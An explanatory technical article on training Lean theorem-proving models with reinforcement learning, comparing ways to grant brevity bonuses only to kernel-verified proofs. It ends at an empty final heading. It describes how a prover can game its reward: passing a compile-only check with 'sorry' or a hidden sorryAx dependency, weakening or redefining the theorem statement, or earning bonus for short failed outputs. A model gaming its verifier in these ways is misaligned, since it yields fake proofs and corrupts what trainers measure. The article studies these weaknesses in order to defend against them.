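# Granting auxiliary prover rewards only to kernel-verified proofs

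## How a prover is trained on a proof checker's verdict

Formal theorem proving means writing mathematical proofs in a language so exact that a computer program can check every step. Programs that support this work are called proof assistants, and all the systems described below use one called Lean. A language model trained to write such proofs is called a prover. Provers appeal to their developers because nobody has to read the output to find out whether it is correct. The checker's verdict can serve directly as the reward in reinforcement learning, in which a model produces outputs, receives a number for each, and becomes more likely to produce the kind that earned high numbers.

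In the simplest setup, the prover receives a reward of 1 for a correct proof and 0 for anything else. Some developers also want to give extra reward for correct proofs that are short, quick to check or easy to read. A common safeguard is to give this extra reward only when the checker has accepted the proof. The safeguard's effect depends on what the checker checks and on how training uses the verdict to update the model.

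### From script to verdict

A Lean theorem begins with a statement that gives its variables, assumptions and claim. The prover has to supply the proof, usually as a script of tactics, which are commands that each transform or close the current goal. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) gives a minimal example. The theorem assumes that one natural number equals another, and the goal is the same equation with its sides swapped. A single tactic closes the goal by applying the symmetry of equality to the assumption. In longer proofs, a tactic may replace the goal with several smaller ones, and the script has to close them all. Kim and Yun (2026) point out in *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* that every step in a script can therefore be sound while the proof as a whole fails because some goal is still open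 at the end.

In a stage called elaboration, Lean runs the script's tactics to build a proof term, a fully explicit expression in Lean's underlying logic. The kernel, a small program inside Lean, then checks this term, rather than the script, against the rules of the logic. According to *Elaboration and Compilation* in the Lean Language Reference, the elaborator handles work such as matching a lemma to a goal, so the kernel doesn't have to. The book *Type Checking in Lean 4* describes the kernel as the minimum machinery needed to construct and check expressions in Lean's logic.

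This division of labor between tactics and the kernel suits machine-written proofs well. A tactic can run any search procedure, however complicated or buggy, because the kernel rejects any faulty proof term the tactic produces. The kernel checks only validity, so it accepts a valid proof whether the script is clumsy or elegant.

### What acceptance has to include

A trainer who rewards every file that compiles will reward some outputs that prove nothing. Lean has a placeholder, `sorry`, that closes any goal, and users write it to mark a gap they mean to fill later. Elaboration turns the placeholder into an axiom named `sorryAx`. An axiom is a statement assumed without proof, and the kernel allows terms that rely on one. The Lean Language Reference's *Axioms* shows the danger with a file that postulates a proof of falsehood and, one line later, derives 2 = 5.

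Lean can list every axiom on which a theorem depends, directly or through other theorems. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* recommends checking that this list contains no axioms beyond the three standard ones, which cover the equality of equivalent propositions, choice and the behavior of quotients. Searching the script for the word `sorry` is not enough. In *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving*, Vamshi and Yang (2026) found model-written proofs that compiled and passed such a search but still depended on `sorryAx`.

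Whether to allow native evaluation is less clear-cut. Lean's compiler carries out a calculation, and the kernel accepts the result without repeating it. This can be much faster, but the proof then also depends on the compiler, and an extra axiom appears in the proof's list of axioms. The Lean Language Reference warns that general use of native evaluation can produce invalid proofs wherever the compiled result would differ from the kernel's. A trainer should decide whether to allow it before offering a bonus for short proofs, because a single call to native evaluation is about as short as a script can get.

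The theorem statement must also be protected from changes, because a model that writes the whole file could weaken the theorem, add an assumption, or redefine a symbol that occurs in it. *Comparator*, a judging tool that the Lean FRO originally developed for AI mathematics competitions, checks for such changes. It takes a trusted file containing the theorem and another containing the proposed proof, builds each in a sandbox, and compares every declaration that the statement uses to confirm that both files state the same theorem. It then checks that the proof uses only permitted axioms and replays it through the kernel, which must accept it.

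From here on, an accepted proof is one that meets all three conditions. V is 1 for an accepted proof and 0 for any other output. This standard is strict, but the Lean Language Reference puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the same category as deliberately misleading ones. Even when V = 1, the formal statement may not express what a mathematician intended.

### One round of training

A prover's policy is the probability distribution over the outputs it can produce for a given theorem. Its success probability, p, is the chance that the checker accepts a single attempt, which is the sum of the probabilities of all outputs with V = 1. When the reward is V, the expected reward is p, so two policies with the same p are equally good under this reward, regardless of their mix of short and long proofs.

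*Leanabell-Prover* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a typical way of raising p. Its 7-billion-parameter model receives a theorem and samples 32 proofs, writing each one in full before Lean checks any of it. Lean then passes or fails each proof. Syntax errors, unsolved goals and timeouts count as failures, but warnings about redundant steps don't affect the reward.

The next step is to work out how good each attempt was relative to the others. Zhang and colleagues use GRPO, group relative policy optimization, which takes the mean reward of the group as its baseline. An attempt's advantage is its distance above or below that baseline, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards:

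A = (R − mean of R) / (standard deviation of R)

If Lean accepts 8 of the 32 attempts and the rewards are 1 for accepted proofs and 0 for failures, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each accepted proof then has an advantage of about +1.73 and each failure about −0.58. If only one attempt succeeds, its advantage is about +5.57 and each of the 31 failures gets about −0.18, so training reinforces a rare success more strongly. If all 32 succeed or all 32 fail, every advantage is zero and the theorem contributes nothing to the update.

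The update changes the model's parameters to raise the probability of outputs with positive advantage and lower that of the others. The basic method has only the verdict on the whole proof, so every token (a word or fragment of text) in an output carries the same advantage. The useless lines of an accepted proof therefore get as much credit as the decisive ones. Kim and Yun try to refine this by adding a score for each tactic. Clipping limits the size of each update, so in *Leanabell-Prover*, moving a token's probability more than 20 percent in the favored direction brings no further gain in the training objective. The updated model then samples new attempts, and the cycle repeats.

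Theorems that a model always or never proves teach it little, so developers choose training problems by difficulty. *Seed-Prover* (Chen, Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) excludes problems that its model proves more than a quarter of the time. Its successor, *Seed-Prover 1.5* (2025), excludes statements that the starting model had proved more than three times and those it could not prove under any form of prompt.

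The two Seed systems use a different algorithm, VAPO, but their main reward is as simple as the one in *Leanabell-Prover*. It is 1 or 0 in the first system and 1 or −1 in the second. (Under GRPO, both scales would give the same advantages, because GRPO subtracts the mean reward and divides by the standard deviation.) With this reward, the share of successful attempts by *Seed-Prover 1.5* rose from about 50 percent to nearly 90 percent over more than a thousand training steps.

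Researchers usually report the result as pass@k, the share of theorems for which at least one of k attempts is accepted. If each attempt at a theorem independently succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one accepted proof is 1 − (1 − p)^k. When p is 5 percent, 32 attempts give about an 81 percent chance. A large k therefore lets a prover succeed on theorems for which p is small but above zero. Chen and colleagues report a problem from the 2022 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) that their model, when not allowed to revise its work, could prove only with a budget of 8,192 attempts. *Leanabell-Prover* reached a pass@32 of 59.8 percent on MiniF2F, a standard set of competition problems in Lean.

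### Why developers want more than the verdict

In July 2025, ByteDance entered Seed-Prover in the IMO. The system missed the deadline on Problem 1, a combinatorics question, and finished the proof after four more days of search (ByteDance Seed, 2025). *ProofOptimizer* (Gu, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) reports that the Lean proof is 4,357 lines long and has sixteen times as many characters as its informal counterpart. Lean accepts the proof, so under a reward of 1 or 0 it earns the same as a valid fifty-line proof.

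Gu and colleagues blame the reward, arguing that provers trained only for correctness write proofs that are correct but convoluted, full of redundant steps, or dependent on heavy automation where a simple step would do. The explanation is plausible, though the Problem 1 proof is not a clean test of it. Seed-Prover found this proof in its most compute-intensive search mode, which starts from thousands of conjectures, collects the ones it can prove as lemmas, and passes hundreds of them to the model for the final attempt. The ranking used to select these lemmas discards those with short proofs. Some of the proof's length may come from this procedure, and some comes from spelling out a hard argument in Lean. Long proofs are common elsewhere too. Axiom Math's *AxiomProver at Putnam 2025* lists proofs of 652, 556 and 1,333 lines for the first three problems of a university competition. Still,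 much of the Problem 1 proof's length was avoidable, since Gu and colleagues' own system later removed 44 percent of it, measured in Lean tokens.

Excessively long proofs cause several problems. Thousands of lines of machine-written code do little to help a reader understand why a theorem is true. A long proof may also take longer to compile, which matters most when it becomes part of a shared library such as mathlib, Lean's main collection of formal mathematics. Developers also often train the next model on the previous model's proofs, and convoluted examples can make learning harder. Gu and colleagues list all three problems and offer preliminary experimental support for the last two.

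Training on the verdict alone does not always make outputs longer. During the training of *Seed-Prover 1.5*, the average attempt shrank from about 28,000 tokens to about 17,000, with no bonus for brevity. But that count includes the model's reasoning and its exchanges with Lean, so the finished proofs may not have gotten shorter. Rewarding style is not entirely new either, since the reward for the first Seed-Prover included a formatting penalty meant to make the model state lemmas before the main theorem.

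Gu and colleagues train a separate model to shorten long proofs. A bonus in the prover's own reward would instead encourage it to write shorter proofs in the first place. The bonus, b, is a score between 0 and 1 for some secondary quality, and a weight, β, determines how much it counts. Brevity is the obvious candidate, measured for example in Lean tokens. Another is a low number of heartbeats, Lean's machine-independent count of the work needed to process a proof.

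### A running example

Consider a family of inequalities between real numbers, of which the simplest says that the sum of two squares is at least twice the product of the numbers. The model knows two ways to prove such a statement. (The scripts use x and y for the numbers, because b stands for the bonus, and both assume that the file imports mathlib.) The first way is a single call to an automated tactic:

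```lean
theorem sum_sq_ge (x y : ℝ) : x ^ 2 + y ^ 2 ≥ 2 * x * y := by
  nlinarith [sq_nonneg (x - y)]
```

The tactic `nlinarith` receives one hint, that the square of x − y cannot be negative. It multiplies known facts together and searches for a combination of the results that yields the goal. The second way spells out the argument:

```lean
theorem sum_sq_ge (x y : ℝ) : x ^ 2 + y ^ 2 ≥ 2 * x * y := by
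  have h1 : 0 ≤ (x - y) ^ 2 := sq_nonneg (x - y)
  have h2 : (x - y) ^ 2 = x ^ 2 - 2 * x * y + y ^ 2 := by ring
  linarith [h1, h2]
```

Here `h1` records that the square is nonnegative, `h2` expands it, and `linarith`, a tactic for linear arithmetic, combines the two. A crude bonus for brevity would set b = 1 for the one-line call and b = 0 for the structured proof.

On this theorem both scripts have V = 1, so the verdict alone gives no reason to prefer either, and a bonus for the shorter one doesn't lower the probability of success. On harder theorems in the family, with more variables or higher powers, the automated search may miss the combination it needs or run out of time. A trainer's time limit can be tight (Kim and Yun allow Lean 15 seconds per proof). If the structured proof succeeds more often on these theorems, the one-line call offers a larger reward when it passes but is more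 likely to fail, and the model must choose which to write before it learns the verdict.

If the bonus is granted only after the kernel accepts a proof, is the best policy the same as it would be with the verdict as the only reward? And what does the bonus change during training, while the model is still far from any best policy and learns only from its own attempts?

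## Ways of making a bonus depend on an accepted proof

The answers to both questions depend on the formula that combines the verdict with the bonus. Developers describe very different formulas in nearly the same words, usually as extra reward for short correct answers, so numerical examples help to tell them apart.

Suppose a trainer allows up to 100 Lean tokens per proof and scores brevity as b = 1 − length/100, instead of using the all-or-nothing score in the running example. Some rules use a penalty instead of a bonus, and here the penalty is c = length/100, or 1 − b. The prover makes three attempts at one theorem. A 10-token automated call fails (b = 0.9), a 60-token structured proof passes (b = 0.4), and a 20-token compact proof passes (b = 0.8). The weight β is 0.5. The trainer also has an older accepted 80-token proof of the theorem and a score q, between 0 and 1, for how far a failed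 attempt got. The failed call has q = 0.4.

| Rule | Formula | Failed call | Long accepted proof | Short accepted proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict only | V | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Ungated bonus | V + βb | 0.45 | 1.20 | 1.40 |
| Additive gated bonus | V(1 + βb) | 0 | 1.20 | 1.40 |
| Multiplicative penalty | V(1 − βc) | 0 | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| Separate bands | 1 + βb if accepted, 0.5q if rejected | 0.20 | 1.20 | 1.40 |
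| Improvement only | V × max(0, (80 − length)/80) | 0 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Best-proof filter | keep the shortest accepted proof as training data | dropped | dropped | kept |

### With and without the gate

Under the ungated reward, the failed call earns 0.45 for being short. The one-word script `sorry` earns even more, almost the whole bonus, because hardly any script is shorter. If the prover cannot yet prove a theorem, every output has V = 0 and the reward is just βb, which is highest for the shortest output.

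Keeping β below 1 at least prevents a failure from outscoring a proof, since a rejected output then earns at most β and an accepted one at least 1. *Leanabell-Prover-V2* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2025) stays well within that limit, with a formatting reward of about 0.2 and a compilation reward of about 1. *Train Long, Think Short* (Hammoud, Alhamoud and colleagues, 2025) exceeds the limit in one of its experiments. Its model solves mathematics problems in ordinary language, and the reward is a weighted sum of scores for correctness, length and format. The length score peaks when the output exactly meets a token budget and falls to zero at twice the budget, whether or not the answer is right. The experiment weights length at 0.6 and correctness at 0.3. If both scores have the same maximum, a wrong answer of ideal length earns 0.6 from these two terms, while a right answer more than twice the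 budget earns 0.3.

The standard gated form multiplies the bonus b by the verdict V, giving a reward of V + βVb, or equivalently V(1 + βb). For an accepted proof, the bonus is still added to the 1, so the accepted proofs in the table earn the same as they did without the gate. Only the failed call loses its 0.45.

The gate also makes mistakes in the acceptance check more harmful. If the trainer sets V = 1 for any file that compiles, `sorry` passes and earns nearly 1.5, about the highest reward available. If the reward were the verdict alone, `sorry` would earn the same as a real proof, but with the bonus it earns more than nearly all real proofs.

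### Penalties instead of bonuses

A trainer who thinks of length as a cost may prefer V(1 − βc), where an accepted proof starts at 1 and loses a fraction for its length. When c = 1 − b, this is the additive form in disguise:

1 − βc = 1 − β + βb = (1 − β)(1 + [β/(1 − β)] b)

The factor 1 − β scales every reward equally, so it doesn't change which policy has the highest expected reward. The rest is a gated bonus with weight β/(1 − β), so a penalty weight of 0.5 corresponds to a bonus weight of 1, and a penalty weight of 0.9 to a bonus weight of 9. Switching from the additive form to the penalty while leaving β at 0.5 therefore doubles the weight on brevity. At β = 1, an accepted proof of maximum length earns 0, the same as a failure, and above 1 it earns less than a failure. The additive form has no such limit on β, because its bonus can only raise an accepted proof's reward.

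*GRPO-LEAD* (Zhang and Zuo, 2025), whose model also solves mathematics in ordinary language, uses a multiplier that can't reach zero. Each correct answer earns exp(−αz), where α = 0.05 and z is the number of standard deviations by which the answer's length exceeds the mean length of the correct answers in its group. If the two accepted proofs in the example were the only correct ones in a group, z would be 1 for the longer proof and −1 for the shorter, and they would earn about 0.95 and 1.05. In a group of eight, the size Zhang and Zuo use, z can't go beyond about ±2.65, so the rewards of correct answers stay between roughly 0.88 and 1.14. A larger α would widen that range, but the rewards would still be above zero.

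The score z depends on the other answers in the group as well as on the answer itself. For example, a 60-token proof receives 0.95 if the other successful proof has 20 tokens, and exactly 1 if it is the only success.

In the first version of the rule, a wrong answer earned 0. Zhang and Zuo changed this to −1 because they saw that training under a tight length limit raised accuracy on single attempts but reduced the number of problems the model got right on every attempt. They attribute this to guessing, since a guess can earn something and an unfinished answer cannot. With −1 for errors and a length factor close to 1, the expected reward is about 2p − 1, where p is the probability that the answer is correct, so it is positive only when p exceeds one half.

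That argument is weaker than it looks, because 2p − 1 rises with p just as p does, and the rule offers no reward of 0 for declining to answer, so a doubtful guess is still better than no answer. The penalty does reduce the relative weight of length. Adding 1 to every reward gives V(1 + exp(−αz)), which is the standard gated form with the exponential in place of the bonus. The gap between right and wrong answers roughly doubles, while the gap between short and long ones stays the same. Since GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward anyway, moving errors from 0 to −1 can have no other effect there. Zhang and Zuo do report better accuracy with the penalty, but their explanation doesn't follow from its formula.

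### Separate bands for accepted and rejected outputs

A strict gate gives every failure the same reward, whether the attempt was one step from a proof or nonsense. Trainers who want to tell these failures apart can reserve one range of rewards for accepted proofs and a lower range for rejected outputs. In the table, accepted proofs earn between 1 and 1.5, and rejected outputs earn between 0 and 0.5 according to their progress.

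Kim and Yun add tactic scores to the verdict. These scores also distinguish between failed proofs, because any tactic that doesn't appear in Lean's error log counts as a verified step, even if Lean rejects the proof.

The choice of score for rejected outputs matters more than the gap between the bands. Replacing q with b turns the banded reward in the table into V + βb, the ungated reward. That reward still favors short failures, even when β is below 1 and the bands don't overlap. A progress score keeps the bonus gated if it actually measures progress. Kim and Yun's criterion may not, because a tactic can run without error and bring the proof no closer to completion.

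In rules that rank outputs against each other, the bands are implicit, and a trainer has to work them out. *Think When You Need* (Yang, Lin and Yu, 2025) compares every pair of answers in a group of N. When one is correct and the other wrong, the correct one gains α points and the wrong one loses α. When both are correct, the shorter one gains 1 and the longer one loses 1. When both are wrong, neither score changes. An answer's reward is its total over all comparisons.

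In the example, with α = 5, the failed call loses both of its comparisons and scores −10. The long proof gains 5 against the failed call and loses 1 to the short proof, for a total of 4. The short proof scores 6.

The extremes come from lopsided groups:

- A correct answer does worst when only one answer in the group is wrong and all the other correct answers are shorter. It gains α once and loses 1 point N − 2 times, which leaves α − (N − 2).
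- A wrong answer does best when the group contains only one correct answer. It loses a single comparison and ends at −α.

Every correct answer therefore outscores every wrong one only if α − (N − 2) > −α, that is, if α > (N − 2)/2. Yang and colleagues train with N = 8 and α = 5, which is above the threshold of 3. The worst-placed correct answer scores −1 and the best-placed wrong one scores −5. With 16 samples the threshold rises to 7, so leaving α at 5 would give the worst-placed correct answer −9 and the best-placed wrong one −5.

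However, these two answers could never occur in the same group. In a group with M wrong answers, the longest correct answer scores M + 1 + (α − 1)N points more than each wrong one, which is positive whenever α is at least 1. In the group of 16 where a correct answer scores −9, the one wrong answer scores −75. The overlap would distort training under a method that compares rewards across theorems, but Yang and colleagues use GRPO, which compares them within a group, so their condition is stricter than their method needs.

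They also add two artificial answers to each round of comparisons, one wrong and one correct at the maximum length, so that every group contains a success and a failure. The artificial answers affect the scores of the real ones but are not used in the update. The threshold for the real answers stays at (N − 2)/2.

### A priority order that the formula reverses

Developers sometimes call a reward lexicographic, after the order of words in a dictionary, where the second letter matters only if the first letters are the same. For a prover, this would mean comparing proofs by correctness first, and by brevity only when they are equally correct. Developers may intend this ordering but use the name for a formula that doesn't guarantee it.

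*EvoIdeator* (2026) provides a clear case, although its subject is far from theorem proving. It trains a model to write research proposals, and another model judges each proposal against nine yes-or-no criteria. Five are primary, among them feasibility and a sound method. The remaining four are secondary and include writing quality and length. The stated principle is a strict hierarchy, with primary objectives satisfied before secondary ones count. The printed rule has two cases:

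- If the proposal meets at least four primary criteria, the reward is the number of primary criteria it meets.
- Otherwise, the reward is the number of criteria it meets out of all nine.

A proposal that meets all five primary criteria earns 5, while one that meets only three of them and all four secondary criteria earns 7, the highest possible reward. If the writer of the second proposal fixes one of its two primary failings, its reward drops from 7 to 4. This happens because the rule stops counting secondary points once a proposal meets four primary criteria, so the fix adds one point and removes four.

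How often this happens depends on the proposals. In the evaluation, which uses a different judge from the one in training, the trained model's first drafts meet about 1.5 primary criteria on average. That is far below the threshold, where the reward is the number of criteria met and meeting another always raises it. After one round of feedback and revision, the average is about 3.2. A typical revised proposal thus meets three primary criteria and two or three secondary ones, for a reward of 5 or 6, and meeting one more primary criterion would lower the reward to 4. The revised drafts also contribute to the training reward, so if the training code follows the printed formula, it discourages improvement when the model is close to the goal.

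A correct version is the reward 5P + S, where P and S are the numbers of primary and secondary criteria met. It always ranks a proposal that meets more primary criteria higher, because all four secondary criteria together add less than one primary criterion. For proofs, the corresponding condition is that no bonus can lift a rejected output above an accepted one. As with ranked answers, one can check this by comparing the lowest reward an accepted proof can receive with the highest reward a rejected output can receive.

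A reward that passes this check doesn't necessarily make a policy put success probability first, as a lexicographic objective requires. Expected reward is an average over many attempts, and ranking single outputs correctly doesn't guarantee the same ranking of averages. Some learning algorithms avoid the problem by keeping the objectives separate throughout training.

### Paying only for improvement

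In all the gated rules so far, an accepted proof earns a substantial reward for being accepted, and brevity adjusts the amount. Gu and colleagues leave out the basic reward altogether. Their model starts from a valid proof x and has to produce a shorter proof y of the same statement. The intended reward is the relative shortening,

R = (|x| − |y|)/|x|

if y is valid and no longer than x, and 0 otherwise, where |x| is the length of x in Lean tokens. (The paper prints the numerator as |y| − |x|. Taken literally, that would give −0.5 for cutting a proof in half and 0 for an invalid one, the opposite of what the text describes.)

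With an 80-token original, the 60-token proof earns 0.25 and the 20-token proof earns 0.75. Because the reward is floored at zero, a valid 85-token proof earns nothing, just like a failed attempt. A valid copy of the original also earns nothing. Brevity affects the reward far more here than in the additive form. The 20-token proof earns three times as much as the 60-token proof, compared with about 1.17 times as much under V(1 + βb) with β = 0.5.

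This is reasonable for a simplifier, because the user already has a correct proof to fall back on. In their evaluation, Gu and colleagues likewise count a failed simplification as leaving the length unchanged. A prover that starts from the bare statement has no such fallback. If its trainer set an 80-token reference and rewarded only shorter proofs, a first correct proof of 85 tokens would get the same reward as `sorry`, and the prover would have no incentive to find it again. Adding 1 for any accepted proof would fix this, and the rule would become a standard gated reward with the shortening as its bonus.

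### Keeping only the best proof

A trainer can also use the bonus to choose which proofs the model imitates, instead of giving a numerical reward. Gu and colleagues use this method, called expert iteration, to train another version of their simplifier. For each of 145,000 starting proofs, the model writes four candidate simplifications, and Lean identifies the shortest correct proof among the candidates and the original. To discourage trivial edits, the trainer keeps that proof as a training example only if it is at most 0.8 times as long as the original. The model then trains on these examples, and the simplified proofs become the starting points of the next round. From the second round on, the training data also include pairs of each original proof and its latest simplification, which show the model larger reductions.

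With the 80-token original, the cutoff is 64 tokens. Both accepted proofs meet it, but only the 20-token proof enters the data. The 60-token proof is left out, like the failed call, though it would have entered if the 20-token proof had not existed.

This filter keeps every rejected output out of training, but the resulting data barely reflect how often a kind of proof fails. If a compact style succeeds on one attempt in four, the chance of at least one success in four attempts is 1 − 0.75^4, or about 68 percent, and one success is enough to supply the training example. The failed attempts are discarded, whereas under GRPO they would have lowered the probability of similar attempts.

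### AlphaProof's cost per tactic

AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's system for proving theorems in Lean, has a length penalty that does not appear to depend on an accepted proof. The system builds a proof one tactic at a time, guided by a tree search. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) defines a reward that subtracts 1 point for each tactic applied, whether or not the attempt ends in a proof, and adds none for success. The episode ends when Lean verifies a complete proof or the computing budget runs out. If a tactic splits the goal into independent subgoals, only the longest branch counts, so the total reward for a finished proof is minus the number of tactics on that branch.

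This reward would fail badly for a prover that writes whole scripts. An empty script applies no tactics and incurs no penalty, so no proof could score higher. AlphaProof avoids this because the agent can't end an episode by giving up. The search continues and penalties accumulate as long as the theorem remains unproved, and the agent can stop them early only by finishing the proof.

AlphaProof also filters attempts during training. It discards failed attempts and trains its network only on completed proofs and disproofs, together with some human-written proofs from mathlib. One part of the network learns by imitation to predict the next tactic in these proofs. Another learns to estimate the return, which in a completed proof is the negative of the number of tactics still to come. Penalties for tactics used in failed attempts therefore don't affect the network's training.

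The preference for short proofs enters mainly through the search, which converts the estimated number of remaining tactics, T, into a value of γ^(T − 1). With γ at 0.99, the figure given in the supplement by Hubert and colleagues, a position 10 tactics from the end has a value of about 0.91, and one 60 tactics away about 0.55, so the search tends to explore the position that seems closer to a finished proof. The preference for short proofs therefore serves partly to help the search find any proof at all. Tactic count is a poor measure of readability, because one tactic can contain a great deal. For example, the supplement includes a proof of a 2020 IMO inequality with only two top-level tactics, the first of which contains five calls to another tactic.

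AlphaProof compares text length directly at one point in its search. When several valid tactics lead to the same Lean state, it keeps the one with the lowest weighted sum of text length and running time. Lean has already rejected the invalid tactics by then, so length and running time only affect the choice among valid tactics that leave the same goals to prove.

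## What it means to keep the optimal policy intact

An optimal policy is one with the highest expected reward among those available. A developer who says that the gate leaves the optimal policy intact could mean any of three things:

- Equality: the gated reward and the verdict alone have exactly the same optimal policies.
- Inclusion: every optimal policy under the gated reward also has the highest possible success probability, although some policies with that success probability may no longer be optimal.
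- Unchanged success: a prover trained with the gated reward proves theorems as often as one trained on the verdict alone.

Equality implies inclusion, but neither implies unchanged success. Both concern the best possible policy, and training may stop far short of it, so unchanged success has to be tested by experiment. For the standard gated reward, V(1 + βb), inclusion has a short proof, but equality is false in nearly every case that would interest a developer.

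### Why every optimal policy succeeds

We consider a single theorem under four assumptions. The number of possible outputs is finite, which any limit on output length guarantees. The checker always gives the same output the same verdict. The checker accepts at least one output within the limit as a proof. The policy can represent any probability distribution over the outputs.

Every accepted proof earns 1 + βb, which is at least 1, and every rejected output earns 0. Let M be the highest reward of any accepted proof. A policy with success probability p earns nothing when it fails and at most M when it succeeds, so

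expected reward ≤ pM.

A policy that always writes a proof worth M has an expected reward of M. An optimal policy can't do worse, so its success probability p must satisfy pM ≥ M. Since M is positive, every optimal policy has p = 1.

In the running example, the one-line call has b = 1 and the structured proof has b = 0. With β = 0.5, M is 1.5, and a policy that fails one time in ten earns at most 1.35, however short its proofs are. By the same bound, a policy whose expected reward is within ε of M succeeds with probability at least 1 − ε/M. The proof doesn't depend on the size of β, so every optimal policy would still succeed with certainty even if β were 100. If the policy can choose its outputs separately for each theorem, the argument applies to each theorem in a training set.

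Arora and Zanette (2025), in *Training Language Models to Reason Efficiently*, prove nearly the same result for models that solve mathematics in ordinary language. Their reward is V(1 − αf), where f lies between 0 and 1 and rises with length, and α is below 1. They assume that the model can represent any distribution over a finite list of responses and that the list includes a correct response to every problem. They take a policy that sometimes answers wrongly, remove the probability of the wrong answers, and scale up the probabilities of the correct ones in proportion. This raises the expected reward, so the original policy was not optimal. (A policy that never answers correctly has no correct answers to scale up, but it earns 0, and any correct answer earns more.) The formula printed just before their proposition omits the factor for correctness and, taken literally, would make the shortest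 response optimal whether or not it is correct. The proof needs this factor, which their original statement of the objective includes.

Scaling also works for Arora and Zanette's reward, where the bound pM doesn't apply because there is no fixed M. They measure length relative to the mean and standard deviation of the lengths of the model's own correct answers, so the reward for a given response changes as the policy changes. Scaling the probabilities of all the correct answers by the same factor doesn't change that mean or standard deviation, so the proof still works.

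However, because this measure is relative, an optimal policy in this setup must be accurate but need not be brief. If a policy always gives the same answer, the length of that answer equals the policy's mean length, whether the answer is short or long. With a small constant to prevent division by zero, the penalty is the same in both cases. The pressure toward shorter answers must therefore come from comparisons between attempts during training.

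### Why the set of optimal policies still changes

When the verdict is the only reward, any mixture of accepted proofs is optimal, but the gated reward restricts the optimal policies to mixtures of the accepted proofs with the highest bonus. The two sets of optimal policies are the same only if all accepted proofs have the same bonus or β is 0. In the running example, a policy that writes the one-line call half the time and the structured proof the other half always succeeds, so it is optimal under the verdict alone. Its expected gated reward is 1.25, below the maximum of 1.5.

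Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) show in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* that two rewards share all their optimal policies exactly when they make the same actions optimal in every state. If writing a whole proof counts as one action, all accepted proofs must earn the same reward and every rejected output must earn less. A bonus that distinguishes between accepted proofs violates this condition by design. This is not a defect in the gate, since a reward with exactly the same optimal policies would give a prover at the optimum no reason to choose the shorter proof.

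The gated optimum matches a lexicographic one. Skalse, Hammond and colleagues (2022), in *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, define a lexicographically optimal policy as one that maximizes the first reward and then, among the policies that do so, maximizes the second. With success first and the bonus second, such a policy succeeds with certainty and always writes a proof with the highest bonus. The gated reward favors the same behavior for any positive β. They warn that a single reward generally can't encode such priorities, but it can here, only because the policy can succeed with certainty.

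An older theorem guarantees equality, meaning that the set of optimal policies stays the same. In *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) assign each state of a task an arbitrary score, called a potential, and add the discounted change in potential to the reward at each step. Over a whole attempt, these additions cancel except for a term that depends only on the starting state, so every policy's expected reward shifts by the same amount. A brevity bonus varies between accepted proofs and doesn't cancel, so inclusion, meaning that every policy optimal under the new reward is also optimal under the original, has to depend on accepted proofs earning more reward than rejected outputs.

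### The same test for other reward formulas

For a particular theorem, inclusion requires only that at least one accepted proof within the length limit receive a higher reward than every rejected output. But a trainer usually doesn't know which proofs are within the limit. If a formula gives some accepted proof no more reward than a rejected output, that proof may be the only one available for some theorem, and an optimal policy for that theorem can then fail. To ensure inclusion for every theorem that has a proof within the limit, a formula must reward every accepted proof more than any rejected output.

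| Rule | Lowest reward if accepted | Highest reward if rejected | Does every optimum succeed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additive gated bonus, V(1 + βb) | 1 | 0 | Yes, for any β |
| Ungated bonus, V + βb | 1 | β | Yes, if β is below 1 |
| Multiplicative penalty, V(1 − βc) | 1 − β | 0 | Yes, if β is below 1 |
| Improvement only | 0 | 0 | Only if a shorter proof is within reach |

When β is below 1, the optimal policy under the ungated reward still succeeds if a proof is within reach. The gate can still matter during training. *Your Models Have Thought Enough* (2025) compares a length reward for correct answers only with one for all answers, using a model that reasons in ordinary language. Restricting the reward to correct answers gave higher accuracy and shorter outputs. The paper attributes this to short wrong answers and long correct ones earning similar rewards without the restriction.

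At a weight of 1, an auxiliary reward can be as large as the reward for correctness. *To Think or Not to Think* (2026) gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, then adds or subtracts the answer's length as a fraction of the maximum. It adds the length if longer answers have been more accurate on that question and subtracts it if shorter ones have. When length is subtracted, a correct answer of maximum length earns 0, and a very short wrong answer earns almost the same. When length is added, a wrong answer of maximum length earns 1, about the same as a very short correct one. The paper describes correctness as the principal term, but that isn't true at these extremes.

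The penalty form has a similar tie at β = 1, where an accepted proof of maximum length earns the same reward as a failure. If that is the only proof within the limit, always proving the theorem and never proving it are both optimal. At β = 1.5 with a limit of 100 tokens, an 80-token proof earns −0.2. If no shorter proof exists, the optimal policy is never to write it. *Not All Tokens Matter* (2025) uses a formula with the same tie. It multiplies accuracy by the square root of 1 − L/L_max, where L is the length and L_max the maximum, so a correct answer of maximum length scores 0. The paper uses the formula to evaluate models, so the tie doesn't affect training, but it would if someone used the formula as a reward.

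The condition that β be below 1 also relies on the cost c never exceeding 1, but a length measured in standard deviations can exceed 1. *Towards Flash Thinking via Decoupled Advantage Policy Optimization* (2025) bases its length term on how much the correct answers in a group vary in length. If c were the number of standard deviations above the mean, any β above 0.38 could push the reward for the longest of eight correct answers below zero, which the exponential multiplier of Zhang and Zuo can't do.

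*ERR+* (2026) instead converts the standardized length into a score between −1 and 1. A correct answer earns a base reward plus α times its score, which is positive for answers shorter than average. A wrong answer earns a lower base reward and can lose up to α for being long but gains nothing for being short. Every correct answer outranks every wrong one if the base rewards are at least α apart. The gate is only partial because length still affects the reward for a wrong answer.

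The improvement-only rule of Gu and colleagues fails the test when the original proof is already the shortest one the system can find, because every output then earns 0 and all policies tie. This is tolerable for a simplifier because the original proof remains as a fallback, which their system often needs. In one experiment, the version trained by expert iteration made 64 attempts to shorten each proof, and its output was valid in 63 percent of attempts on MiniF2F and only 27 percent on PutnamBench, a set of university competition problems. A prover without that fallback would earn the same reward for leaving the theorem unproved as for proving it.

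### How realistic the assumptions are

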